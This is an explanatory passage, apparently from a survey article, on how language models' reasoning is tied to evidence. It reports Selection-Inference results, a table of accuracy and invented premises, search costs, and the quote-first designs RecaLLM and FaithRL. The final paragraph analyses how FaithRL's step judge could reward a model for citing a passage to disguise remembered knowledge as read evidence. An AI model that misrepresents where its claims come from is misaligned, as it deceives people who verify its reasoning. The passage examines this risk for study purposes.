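Restricting the steps improved accuracy in the early tests. Across ten reasoning tasks, Creswell and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model answered 58.75% of questions correctly with Selection-Inference and 41.32% with an ordinary chain of thought. A 280-billion-parameter model with a chain of thought reached 44.03%. Without any written steps, the smaller model scored only 2.94%, but it scored 57.31% when it could choose from a list of answers. Much of that failure therefore came from not giving answers in the expected form.

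The advantage is smaller against stronger systems. The next table shows results on the school science questions when the store also contains irrelevant statements. The third system writes its proof freely, with the question as part of its input, but a separate component produces the answer from the proof's last line. Both this system and the version of Selection-Inference shown here also use a search that builds several traces and keeps the best.

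| System | Correct answers | Problems with made-up facts |
|---|---|---|
| Full proof, then answer | 7.8% | 60% |
| EntailmentWriter, then answer | 35.0% | 0% |
| Free proof with search | 76.2% | 40% |
| Selection-Inference with search | 72.9% | 0% |

Keeping invented premises out of the trace lowers accuracy by 3.3 points here. On the logic puzzles, Selection-Inference is instead more accurate than free proofs, at 88.1% versus 85.4%.

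Long chains remain difficult. Without the search over traces, accuracy on the puzzles falls from 98.3% for one-step proofs to 38.4% for five-step ones. The search raises five-step accuracy to 63.4% but requires much more computation. Even without it, a five-step answer takes ten calls to a model, plus those that decide whether to stop. In a hypothetical search that keeps three traces and tries five continuations of each, a single step needs 15 selections, 15 inferences and 15 quality scores. Both papers also assume that the store already contains everything needed to answer, but a search engine's results may not.

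### Quoting the evidence first

Two recent designs let the model read everything but control what it writes. The guidelines for rewriting reasoning traces in *RecaLLM* (2026) require the model to quote a passage before using a name, number or date from it. The quote should preferably be a whole supporting sentence rather than several fragments. A reader can then check each borrowed fact where it appears in the reasoning.

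But after writing the quotation, the model can still use the rest of the input and its memory, so quoting doesn't restrict it in the way Selection-Inference does. The guidelines also apply to existing reasoning, so an editor who rewrites a trace inserts the quotation into an argument that was produced without it. A model that learns from such traces will write the quotation first, so the quotation can influence what follows, but it may not.

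*FaithRL* (2026) uses a judge for each step, as Zhou and colleagues do for each link. The judge passes a step only if it contains meaningful reasoning and the evidence fully supports it, and it must ignore general knowledge. However, the instructions to the model being judged allow it to answer from the references "or your own knowledge". If the model writes that it remembers Utzon was Danish, and no passage confirms this, the step fails. If a passage mentions Denmark, the model can pass by citing it, whether or not it needed to read it. Such a reward discourages unsupported steps, but it may also teach a model to present what it remembers as something it read.
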